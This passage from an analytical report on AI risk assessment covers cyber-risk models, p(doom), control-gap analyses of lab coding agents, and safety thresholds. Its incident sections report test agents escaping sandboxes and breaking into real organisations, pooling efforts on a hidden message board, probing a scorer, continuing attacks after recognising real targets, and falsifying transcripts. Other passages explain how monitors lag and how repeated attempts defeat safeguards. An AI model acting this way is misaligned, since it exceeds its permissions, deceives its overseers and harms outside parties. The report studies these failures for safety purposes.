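They assumed that an attacker has to succeed at every step, so small improvements compound. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 60 per cent chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70 per cent, it succeeds about 17 per cent of the time. If AI also leads to 50 per cent more attackers, 50 per cent more attempts per attacker and 20 per cent more damage per successful attack, the expected loss is nearly six times as high.

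The inputs came from several places.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Risk without useful AI | Case studies and reports from government, police, media and industry, with one expert reviewing each model |
| What AI can do | Cybench (40 hacking-contest puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws) |
| Effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small firms | Nine human experts |
| Effect of AI on the other eight kinds of attack | Five simulated experts, all played by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

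The weakest link is between the second row and the last two. There are no data on how much ransomware will increase once an AI system can solve a particular puzzle, so Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts for estimates. They approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range and reasons for every combination of input and puzzle, then discussed them with the others and answered again. This took so much work that the team did it for only one kind of attack. For the rest, the team had the language model answer using five professional biographies, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

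With the best AI of October 2025, the models showed a higher expected loss from seven of the nine kinds of attack. With AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the expected losses were significantly higher still. No single factor explained the increases across all nine models.

The largest estimated increase from the AI of the time was in amateur phishing, which means tricking people with fake messages. This may well be right, since language models are good at writing personal emails. But neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate therefore depends on a simulated expert extrapolating from hacking puzzles to persuasive writing.

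For state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms, the expected loss went down, partly because the simulated experts predicted that the AI of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The averages also fell because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose an input has a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.1 to 10, and follows a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be above ten times the median as below a tenth of it. The high values pull its mean up to 2.7. If an estimator keeps the same median but narrows the range to between a third and 3, the mean falls to 1.25. The expected loss is then less than half what it was, although the estimate of harm from a typical attack has not changed.

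The team could compare human and simulated experts for ransomware against small firms. The simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6 per cent of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the model multiplied the estimates together, the human ones produced a much larger increase in total losses, in places more than ten times as large. A minority of very high values pulled the mean of the human result above the middle half of the distribution.

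Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and both gave some odd answers. One human expert estimated that an input would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate regardless of the AI's capability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less.

The models also assume that defenders do not respond and that attackers can get around every safeguard on an AI system, which probably makes the estimated losses too high. Leaving out entirely new kinds of attack and not modelling rare, enormous losses separately probably has the opposite effect. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the comparisons may help people set priorities. As with reactor designs, though, comparisons are reliable only if the same errors affect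 both sides, and narrow ranges distort some of these nine models more than others.

The best argument for publishing such numbers is that they let experts see exactly where they disagree. A critic can accept the estimated number of gangs but reject their estimated success rate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also takes this approach, recommending networks of linked probabilities for setting limits on risk.

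### How uncertainty builds up

Suppose a loss is the product of five factors. Each follows a lognormal distribution, and the analyst is 90 per cent sure of knowing it to within ten times either way. If the errors are independent, some of the high guesses will cancel out low ones. On a scale where each factor of ten counts as 1, the range for each factor is ±1, and the range for the product is ±√5, or ±2.24:

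10^√5 ≈ 170

The analyst therefore knows the product to within a factor of about 170 either way. If the errors are perfectly correlated, none of them cancel and the factor is 100,000.

If the median estimate is a loss of $10 million a year, the 90 per cent range runs from about $58,000 to $1.7 billion with independent errors, and from $100 to $1 trillion if the errors move together. With independent errors, the expected loss, or mean, is about $1.3 billion, which is over 130 times the median, and about 94 per cent of the distribution lies below it. Two analysts could therefore agree on every input and still give a minister figures of $10 million and $1.3 billion, because one reported the median and the other the mean. If the errors move together, the formula gives an expected loss thousands of times larger than the world economy. The analyst would then have to cap the losses, and the mean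 would depend on the cap, as it does with fat-tailed climate damage.

Errors in the inputs to AI risk models are probably correlated to some extent. Someone who overestimates AI's capabilities is likely to overestimate both the number of attackers and the number of successful attacks, and a misleading benchmark affects every input that depends on it. Murray and colleagues partly account for this by drawing all the inputs in each simulation from the same expert, so that one person's pessimism affects the whole calculation. This does not help if all the experts make the same mistake.

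Experiments can narrow the range for a single factor. In February 2026, researchers published a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with practical work in a biology laboratory. They estimated that novices had 1.4 times as much success with AI as without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval extends by a factor of 1.9 either way, far less than a factor of ten. If analysts knew five factors that well, they would know the product to within a factor of about four if the errors were independent, or 24 if the errors moved together.

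But the trial's results are consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate, making no difference or lowering it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it could not measure how much later models help. And a novice's success in the laboratory is not enough to estimate the risk of a biological attack. That would also require knowing how many people would try, whether they could obtain the materials and how many others would die, and nobody can run a trial to find out. Murray and colleagues agree that controlled trials would be better evidence than expert opinion for cyberattacks, but point out that nobody could realistically run one on state hackers attacking espionage targets.

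### Loss of control

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that quantitative modelling breaks down for the risk of losing control of the AI itself. The paper covers AI agents that work inside the company that develops them. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes these agents make to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. It considers the approach SaferAI uses for cyberattacks and finds that every stage fails when applied to loss of control.

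There is no agreed list of the steps that lead to loss of control, as MITRE ATT&CK provides for cyberattacks, so each analyst has to invent a chain of events, and the resulting probability depends on how finely they divide it. If an analyst divides the chain into four steps and gives each a 50 per cent chance, the overall probability is about 6 per cent, but with eight steps at 50 per cent each it is about 0.4 per cent. An analyst who uses more steps should give each a higher probability, since a smaller step is easier to complete once the previous one has happened, but people have trouble making that adjustment for events they have never seen.

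There are also no precedents for a catastrophic loss of control. By the 3/T rule from software testing, three years without one show only that the rate is probably below one a year. Near misses are more common. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An essay in Breakthrough Journal blames impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment, training that had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI's decision to switch off its standard safeguards. On that account, the break-in is weak evidence about commercial products. Someone more worried could reply that the agents still escaped an environment meant to contain them. Nuclear researchers can estimate how close an incident came to core damage because they have a model of the remaining steps. There is no comparable model for AI, so two analysts could disagree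 widely about how close the Hugging Face break-in came to catastrophe.

The last missing input is a measure of what models tend to do, as opposed to what they can do. Carlucci and colleagues consider the existing tests too immature to rely on. Wisakanto and colleagues add that capable models can detect a test and adapt to it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would therefore get a reassuring score in the case where the score matters most.

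An assessor can still choose a likelihood band for loss of control in the PRA spreadsheet, but that choice would rest almost entirely on the assessor's opinion. Carlucci and colleagues therefore turned to STPA and related methods, which do not need a probability.

### The dispute over p(doom)

"P(doom)" is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The estimates vary enormously, and some, like Geoffrey Hinton's 50 per cent, are admitted guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such figures. They first published the essay in 2024 and reissued it because they thought p(doom) estimates were influencing policy more than ever but were no more rigorous than before.

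Narayanan and Kapoor say there are only three known ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability. One is to count similar events in the past. An insurer can do this for car accidents, and choosing a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by about 20 per cent. This is harder for a political event such as a country leaving the euro, but a forecaster can still look at other broken treaties or failed negotiations. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what the forecasters most need to know.

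The second way is to deduce the probability from a theory. Sherlock Holmes can give exact odds of catching a thief once he knows that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Scientists can do something similar for asteroids, using past observations and well-understood physical laws. There is no such theory of how societies will develop and use AI.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people are used to probabilities that come from a tested method, so they give a guess more weight when it has a number attached. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan himself advises a large forecasting project about AI. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept, and citing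 an expert's estimate of 10 per cent does not meet that standard.

They are right that no tested method supports the numbers. The usual reply is that a government has to decide something, and any decision implies a view of the probability. Officials who refuse to state that view still act on it, but nobody else can examine it. Wisakanto and colleagues make a related argument for preferring rough estimates to unchecked intuitions.

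Invented figures can show how far this reply goes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, very roughly a decade of the world's economic output, and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. By expected loss, the measure is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeds the measure's cost divided by $100 trillion.

| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above |
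|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $50 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| $5 trillion | 1 in 20 |

People whose estimates of p(doom) range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 should all support the first two measures, and they need to settle their disagreement only to decide on the third. Calculating how probable catastrophe must be to justify a measure's cost is more useful than arguing about whose p(doom) is correct, because the decision to adopt a cheap measure may be the same across all their estimates.

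But a government might reject the $50 billion measure even if it thinks the chance is 1 in 2,000 or higher. It may doubt that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk, which is as hard to estimate as the chance itself. It may also value the loss differently or reject expected loss as a decision rule. A decision therefore reflects several judgements, not just a probability, and the reply is right that officials should state those judgements.

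The two sides also disagree about who has to justify their position. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions take away people's freedom and may cost them money. Physicists at Brookhaven and CERN had to justify switching on their machines, because an accident would have killed people who had never agreed to the risk. Both principles apply to AI. If the probability is too uncertain to justify a restriction, it is also too uncertain to reassure the people an accident would harm. We cannot settle which principle should count for more by improving the forecast.

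The essay in Breakthrough Journal is also sceptical of p(doom), partly on the grounds that extinction is the wrong thing to measure. It describes a 2025 RAND Corporation study that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although they could kill hundreds of millions and perhaps billions. Suppose AI created a 1 in 100 chance of a war that killed a billion people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. The war would account for 10 million expected deaths and extinction for 8 million, so a government that looked only at the chance of extinction would miss more than half of the expected deaths.

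## AI coding agents inside a laboratory: looking for gaps in control

An AI coding agent uses a language model to write, run and correct code with little supervision. Frontier AI companies use these agents on their own software, so an agent may be changing the tools the company uses to train, test or monitor its models. Carlucci and colleagues saw no sound way to estimate the probability of losing control of these agents, so they looked for weaknesses in how developers control them.

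Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic AI developer that takes sensible precautions, and asked what could still go wrong. They based the model mainly on the published safety policies and reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on Californian and European law. At this hypothetical company, automated monitors read the agents' work and pass suspicious cases to people. Engineers review new code before it joins the shared codebase, and approve unusual commands. Some agents run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what they can reach.

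### Control tasks with no named owner

Carlucci and colleagues began by examining the plan with STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method from a 2015 MIT thesis by Fleming. STECA checks a description of a system for missing pieces, such as a command that nobody has the job of giving or a controller that gets no feedback. AI companies don't publish such a description in a single document, so the researchers wrote one from public sources. It contained 15 controllers, some human and some automated, and 21 control relationships. They found about 50 points where the plan was incomplete or needed checking for consistency.

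The public documents name no one responsible for four of the 21 tasks: maintaining the rules on what agents may access, assessing the catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model that people no longer trust, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California requires developers to assess this risk and report these incidents, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who is responsible.

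Enforcement has a similar gap. The documents describe mechanisms that block commands and restrict access, but not who writes and updates the rules those mechanisms apply. If engineers keep adding small exceptions, a code reviewer will see each one but may never see how much the exceptions together have loosened the rules.

Carlucci and colleagues also say that a named official can widen a model's use, by approving it for temporary internal use before an audit is complete, but that nobody has the matching power to narrow it. Their appendix partly contradicts this, because it lets the same official "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making scaling decisions. The real gap seems to be only that nobody has the stated job of pulling back a model already in use.

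Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have filled all these gaps privately. An employee could probably check several of them by asking a coworker, but an outsider can't. The second half of a STECA compares the plan's requirements with evidence such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marks each requirement as met, violated or unknown. Those marked unknown become a list of things for developers to disclose.

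### Interventions that come too late

For their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a simpler diagram with three controllers: a safety and security team, the software engineers and the coding agent. The engineers and the agent are themselves controlled. One of the eight hazards is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. An unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done the damage. The order may be late because the warning was waiting in a queue, or because the team recognised the danger but needed approval to act.

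According to the public documents, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent finishes an interaction. Suppose the agent has started something that becomes irreversible after 20 minutes, and approval to intervene takes another 15. The order to intervene would come about 25 minutes too late, however accurate the monitor is. An automatic stop would help, but each false alarm would interrupt useful work, and an STPA does not determine how many interruptions are worth accepting.

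### Safeguards that drift together

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) in a 2012 book. It starts from the observation that people rarely do a job exactly the same way twice. Most of this variation is harmless. Analysts list the activities in a system and trace how the output of each affects the others. They then ask what would happen if several activities were done less carefully than usual at the same time, though each was still within its normal range.

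Carlucci and colleagues applied this to six activities, including writing code, reviewing it and monitoring the agents. They noticed that one set of policies governs the engineers, the agents, the reviewers and the monitors. Over several months, managers might grant exceptions to save time, remove alarms that have never detected a problem, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while the agents write more code. All of these decisions weaken the safeguards, even though each can be reasonable.

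In a hypothetical example, three independent safeguards each miss 1 problem in 10, so all three miss 1 in 1,000. If each worsens to 3 in 10, all three miss 27 in 1,000. An auditor who examined only one safeguard would find it three times worse, while the combination had become 27 times worse. If the safeguards had also come to miss the same problems, all three could miss as many as 300 in 1,000. A reactor analyst would call this a common-cause failure and could include it in a PRA, given data on how the safeguards change over time.

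FRAM also led to three other patterns. A developer may start using a new model while its monitors are still set up for the old one. Reviewers may gradually come to use agent-written code as the standard for judging later code. Because an agent supplies an explanation with its code, a reviewer may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of examining the code independently. This last pattern would be fairly easy to test by giving reviewers the same flawed code with and without an explanation and counting how many find the flaw.

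### How far the findings go

Nobody has yet confirmed these patterns inside a company. Carlucci and colleagues used only public documents, which describe how companies intend work to be done, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how people do it. Other analysts might have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. The team also used a language model to generate many of the candidate scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered.

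They did not rank their findings, because they thought likelihood estimates based on public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They expect people inside each company to set priorities, using records of past incidents and of how much code each reviewer handles.

They would also like developers to report regularly on how long it takes to respond to an alert, how much agent-written code there is for each reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Detailed figures could help an attacker, so those would go to an auditor in confidence. A steady rise in response times would show that a control was getting weaker, though nobody could calculate the probability of a catastrophe from such figures.

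### A checklist of causes

An STPA team still has to think of reasons why control might fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists prompts for this step. It goes through each part of a simple control loop in which people give commands to a system containing an AI and get feedback from it. Sean Fillingham, one of the paper's five authors, also worked on the Carlucci study.

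The people in charge may have poor safety rules, react too slowly or depend on the AI too much to switch it off. They may relax a precaution because no accident has happened, when they have only been lucky. They may misjudge the AI's goals or capabilities. Feedback may be late or false. The AI may also refuse a command, in one scenario because it correctly sees that obeying would break a safety limit.

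Barrett and colleagues tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the list easy to use and many of its prompts relevant. But they had written it themselves, and no second team worked without it for comparison, so the trial can't show how much the prompts helped.

The detailed framework leaves out groups of AI agents, systems that improve or modify themselves, systems with no single controller, and people and AI sharing the controller's job. It is not a method for making an AI's goals match its developers' intentions. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the framework could apply to AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if a proposed system has no workable control structure, modelling it could help designers see that they should not build it.

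### Two sets of incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, though they call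 those agents "often-unreliable".

Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI says a main cause of the incident was agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. If they are right, hiding the answers better would have helped less than removing the impossible tasks. The agents planned on the assumption that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

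In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw activity on a message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. Agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the first alert that led OpenAI to discover them came on 19 July. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

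Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. In one run, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

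Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this average is misleading because four of the six came from a single test, in which an invented company had the same name as a real website. The rate for that test was almost certainly much higher. A letter published by the Office of US Representative Casar objects that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

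### False beliefs and faulty parts

Neither company's account uses STPA, so the following analysis is this report's interpretation. In STAMP's terms, a false belief about isolation is a wrong process model.

| What went wrong | As a control problem | Would a part-by-part analysis find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests had an open route to the internet | Anthropic, Irregular and Claude all took the tests to be isolated | Yes, as a wrong setting |
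| The instructions said there was no internet access | Claude used a false statement to interpret what it saw | Probably not, since nothing had broken |
| OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service with unknown flaws | OpenAI took the agents to be isolated | Partly, as a weak point common to all of them |
| OpenAI's monitors did not cover these tests | The company got no feedback | Yes, as a missing safeguard |
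| The warning in May did not lead to action in time | The people in charge had an outdated picture | Only if the analysis covered management |
| Agents pooled their work | OpenAI was controlling a group, not separate agents | Probably not |

Engineers could have found much of this with older methods. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been largely relying on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. On a fault tree, the failure of that layer would appear as a single event sufficient to cause the accident, which is one of the first things an analyst looks for.

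The false statement in the instructions better illustrates what STPA adds. Claude's judgement was a possible backup, because a model that notices it is attacking a real company can stop. Telling Claude that it had no internet access weakened this backup. The statement was false only when the configuration was wrong, which was when the backup mattered. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is a constraint that still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

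A false belief that the test was isolated from the internet explains only part of Claude's behaviour. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded from weak evidence that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where it was allowed to use the internet, so there was no mistake about isolation.

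Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making the model behave as its developers intend. By the end of August it also attributed them to the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

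At OpenAI, it was the company that falsely believed the agents were isolated. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and many joined it anyway, while some refused. An analyst who assumed the 1,200 agents were isolated and treated them as 1,200 separate small risks would have missed how much they could do together. Barrett and colleagues' list would not have helped the analyst catch this mistake, because it leaves out groups of agents.

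The incidents also provide a rough check on Carlucci and colleagues' findings. The latest dated source they cite is from May 2026, so, unlike Leveson at Moerdijk, they were probably not working backwards from the accidents. OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that ownership of this task had been a problem. OpenAI did intervene too late, though the delay was days or weeks rather than 30 minutes. Anthropic says that by the spring its staff were producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms. That resembles the overloaded reviewers in the FRAM analysis.

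The match is loose, however, because the study was about agents working on a company's code, and its STPA diagram does not include an evaluation or an outside testing partner. Carlucci and colleagues also discarded a FRAM pattern in which data leaks through side effects, because they judged it unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. What happened at OpenAI differed from that pattern, but it is a reason to trust assumed safeguards less.

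### When the agent works against the controls

Engineers developed most hazard analysis for equipment, such as valves, that doesn't search for ways around safeguards, and for staff who are mostly trying to do their jobs. An AI agent may instead treat a safety constraint as an obstacle to finishing its task. FRAM is unsuited to analysing this behaviour. As Carlucci and colleagues explain, it covers variation among people and systems doing their best, and an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption.

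STPA works better here, and Barrett and colleagues say it works equally well for security. As with the faulty MCAS sensor, analysts can identify many hazards without first predicting who or what will cause them. A false record of an agent's actions is dangerous whether a fault corrupted it or the agent altered it, and in both cases the safety team needs a second record that the agent cannot change. This is a practical concern because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

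A safeguard that works well against accidents may work badly against repeated attempts. Suppose it stops 999 attempts in 1,000. An agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If it then tells other agents how it got through, they may need only one attempt each. Engineers therefore can't apply a failure rate measured on ordinary mistakes to an agent that keeps trying.

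Gaps in the analysis also matter more for a coding agent than for a chemical plant. If analysts miss a way that an accident could happen in a plant, it is dangerous only if events happen to unfold that way. An agent with an impossible task may try one route after another until it finds the one the analysts missed. It may also know what to look for, since it may be able to read about its own safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can inspect their safeguards' documentation and code.

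Security teams deal with this by attacking their own systems. Before an evaluation begins, Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. This usefully supplements STPA because the search for gaps no longer depends only on what the analysts can imagine. But by the 3/T rule, 300 failed attempts would show only that the chance of escape is probably below 1 in 100 per attempt. Even that assumes the model tries as hard in these tests as it will later.

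Developers can also try to make agents less inclined to attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in said better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. OpenAI also found that a model could be more than a hundred times less inclined to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A hundredfold reduction would cut the 700 attackers to seven, but a single agent set up the main message board that the others joined.

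## Thresholds and safety cases: deciding that a frontier model is safe enough

Engineers can't close every gap in control, so before a company trains or releases a model, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence is good enough. Nuclear and chemical regulators have set limits on risk for decades, mostly as numbers. AI developers and lawmakers instead mostly describe what a model can do and ask for an argument that it is safe.

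### The American reactor goals

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission's recommendations led the NRC to write safety goals for reactors, which it published in 1986. The general aim is that a plant's neighbours should bear "no significant additional risk" to life and health. To make this measurable, the NRC limited the average neighbour's risk of dying soon after a reactor accident to 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying from all other accidents. If an American has a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, the limit is 5 in 10 million. A similar limit covers cancer.

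These limits apply to each person's risk, so they treat separate deaths and mass deaths alike. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has exactly the permitted risk. The plant would meet the limit whether one person died every 2,000 years on average or all 1,000 died together once every 2 million years on average.

An NRC staff paper (1998) pointed out other gaps in the goals. They did not cover damage to society of the kind Chernobyl caused. They also used annual averages, which can hide short periods when some shutdown work makes a reactor much more dangerous. If the risk is 20 times its usual level for two weeks, the average for the year rises by only about 73 per cent.

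The commission told its staff in 1990 to treat the goals as defining "how safe is safe enough". But the policy was not a regulation, as Travers (2001) explained in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. It mainly influenced the guidelines staff used to decide whether to require improvements at existing plants.

### Stricter limits for larger accidents

An F–N curve shows the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage. Regulators such as the CER, which oversaw energy safety in Ireland, have used it to measure the risk to society as a whole. A regulator can draw a limit on the chart and ask a plant's owner to keep the plant's curve below it.

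Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set one point on such a limit in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001): an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE later estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 British sites with dangerous chemicals exceeded this criterion.

Analysts often extend the point into a line on which F is 0.01/N, so an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. The Netherlands has used a steeper line, 0.001/N², on which an accident ten times as large must be a hundred times as rare. The table compares two invented plants, each with only one possible kind of accident.

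| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the accident | 10 | 1,000 |
| Yearly frequency | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Limit on the British line | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Limit on the Dutch line | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The expected loss is the same at both plants, and both are a hundred times below the British line. By the Dutch line, plant A just passes and plant B is a hundred times over the limit. People who think each death matters equally will object that money spent on plant B could save more lives elsewhere. The Dutch line makes sense only if killing 1,000 people at once is worse than killing them in a hundred separate accidents, perhaps because a town can't recover from it.

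The steeper Dutch line also limits the total expected loss. If both lines start at a single death, a plant that follows the British line exactly has an expected loss of 0.075 deaths a year when its largest possible accident kills 1,000 people, and 0.144 when it kills a million. Each tenfold increase in the size of the largest accident adds the same amount, as in the fat-tailed distribution whose mean is infinite. On the Dutch line, the expected loss stays at about 0.0016 deaths a year however large the worst accident is.

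Neither line is much use for judging extinction risk. Extended to 8 billion deaths, even the British line would allow extinction only once in about 800 billion years. For almost any technology, the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than that.

### As far as reasonably practicable

British law also requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"), written for sites with dangerous chemicals, divides risks into three regions. If the risk is intolerable, the employer must reduce it almost regardless of cost. In the middle region, the employer has to justify not reducing the risk further. If the risk is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date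 good practice may be enough. For members of the public, the middle region runs from a 1 in 1,000,000 to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

This rule still puts pressure on owners to improve after they have met a limit, but they may have to do very little if the benefit is calculated from expected deaths. Removing the whole risk at plant B would save 0.004 lives over 40 years. If a life is worth £2 million and "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the owner need spend no more than £80,000 to prevent an accident that would kill 1,000 people. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* therefore says that these judgements must take account of the possibility of many deaths at once. The owner and the regulator still have to agree on how much extra spending that possibility justifies.

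### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that an AI model might be able to do. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or explain why they are already adequate. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

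The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and a fourth covers systems that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

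Under Anthropic's policy, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument", for example that its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Crossing a threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy does not quantify "strong" or "significantly". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like, and says it would probably be best for third parties to judge the arguments.

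Anthropic also weakened its own obligations in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now recommends that the whole industry make the strong arguments but does not promise to do so alone, arguing that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace. It does promise to delay a highly capable model until it has such an argument if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

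*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence by the person who led the rewrite, adds that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to admit constraints than to retain promises it would not follow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions.

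Anthropic's reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave everyone in danger. Suppose five developers have similar models, and there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if any of them goes ahead. Each can say that stopping alone would change nothing, so all five go ahead and the chance remains 1 per cent. The policy partly guards against this by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge the total risk, and by requiring its board and a separate trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

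### Deriving a threshold from a limit on risk

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, stated as a likelihood and a severity. Other industries use this kind of limit, and AI developers would use it to help set capability thresholds. They would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions, because it is easier to test what a model can do than to estimate the risk directly.

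With invented numbers, suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. Two groups try each year, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the safeguards. If s is the chance that a group succeeds once it has the model's full help:

2 × 0.01 × s = 0.0001, so s = 0.005

The capability threshold is then the test score at which experts think a group's chance of success would reach 0.5 per cent. But if there might be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 attempts a year, the chance of success used to set the threshold could range from 5 per cent down to 0.05 per cent. Converting a test score into a chance of success adds further uncertainty, as the efforts to model AI-assisted cyberattacks found.

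Developers have widely adopted capability thresholds, but Anthropic's policy sets no numerical risk limit from which to derive them. Without such a limit, it is hard to say whether a threshold is too high. The main benefit of the proposal to derive thresholds from a risk limit may have been that developers would have to state how much risk they accept, even if the calculation that followed was rough.

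### Has the threshold been crossed?

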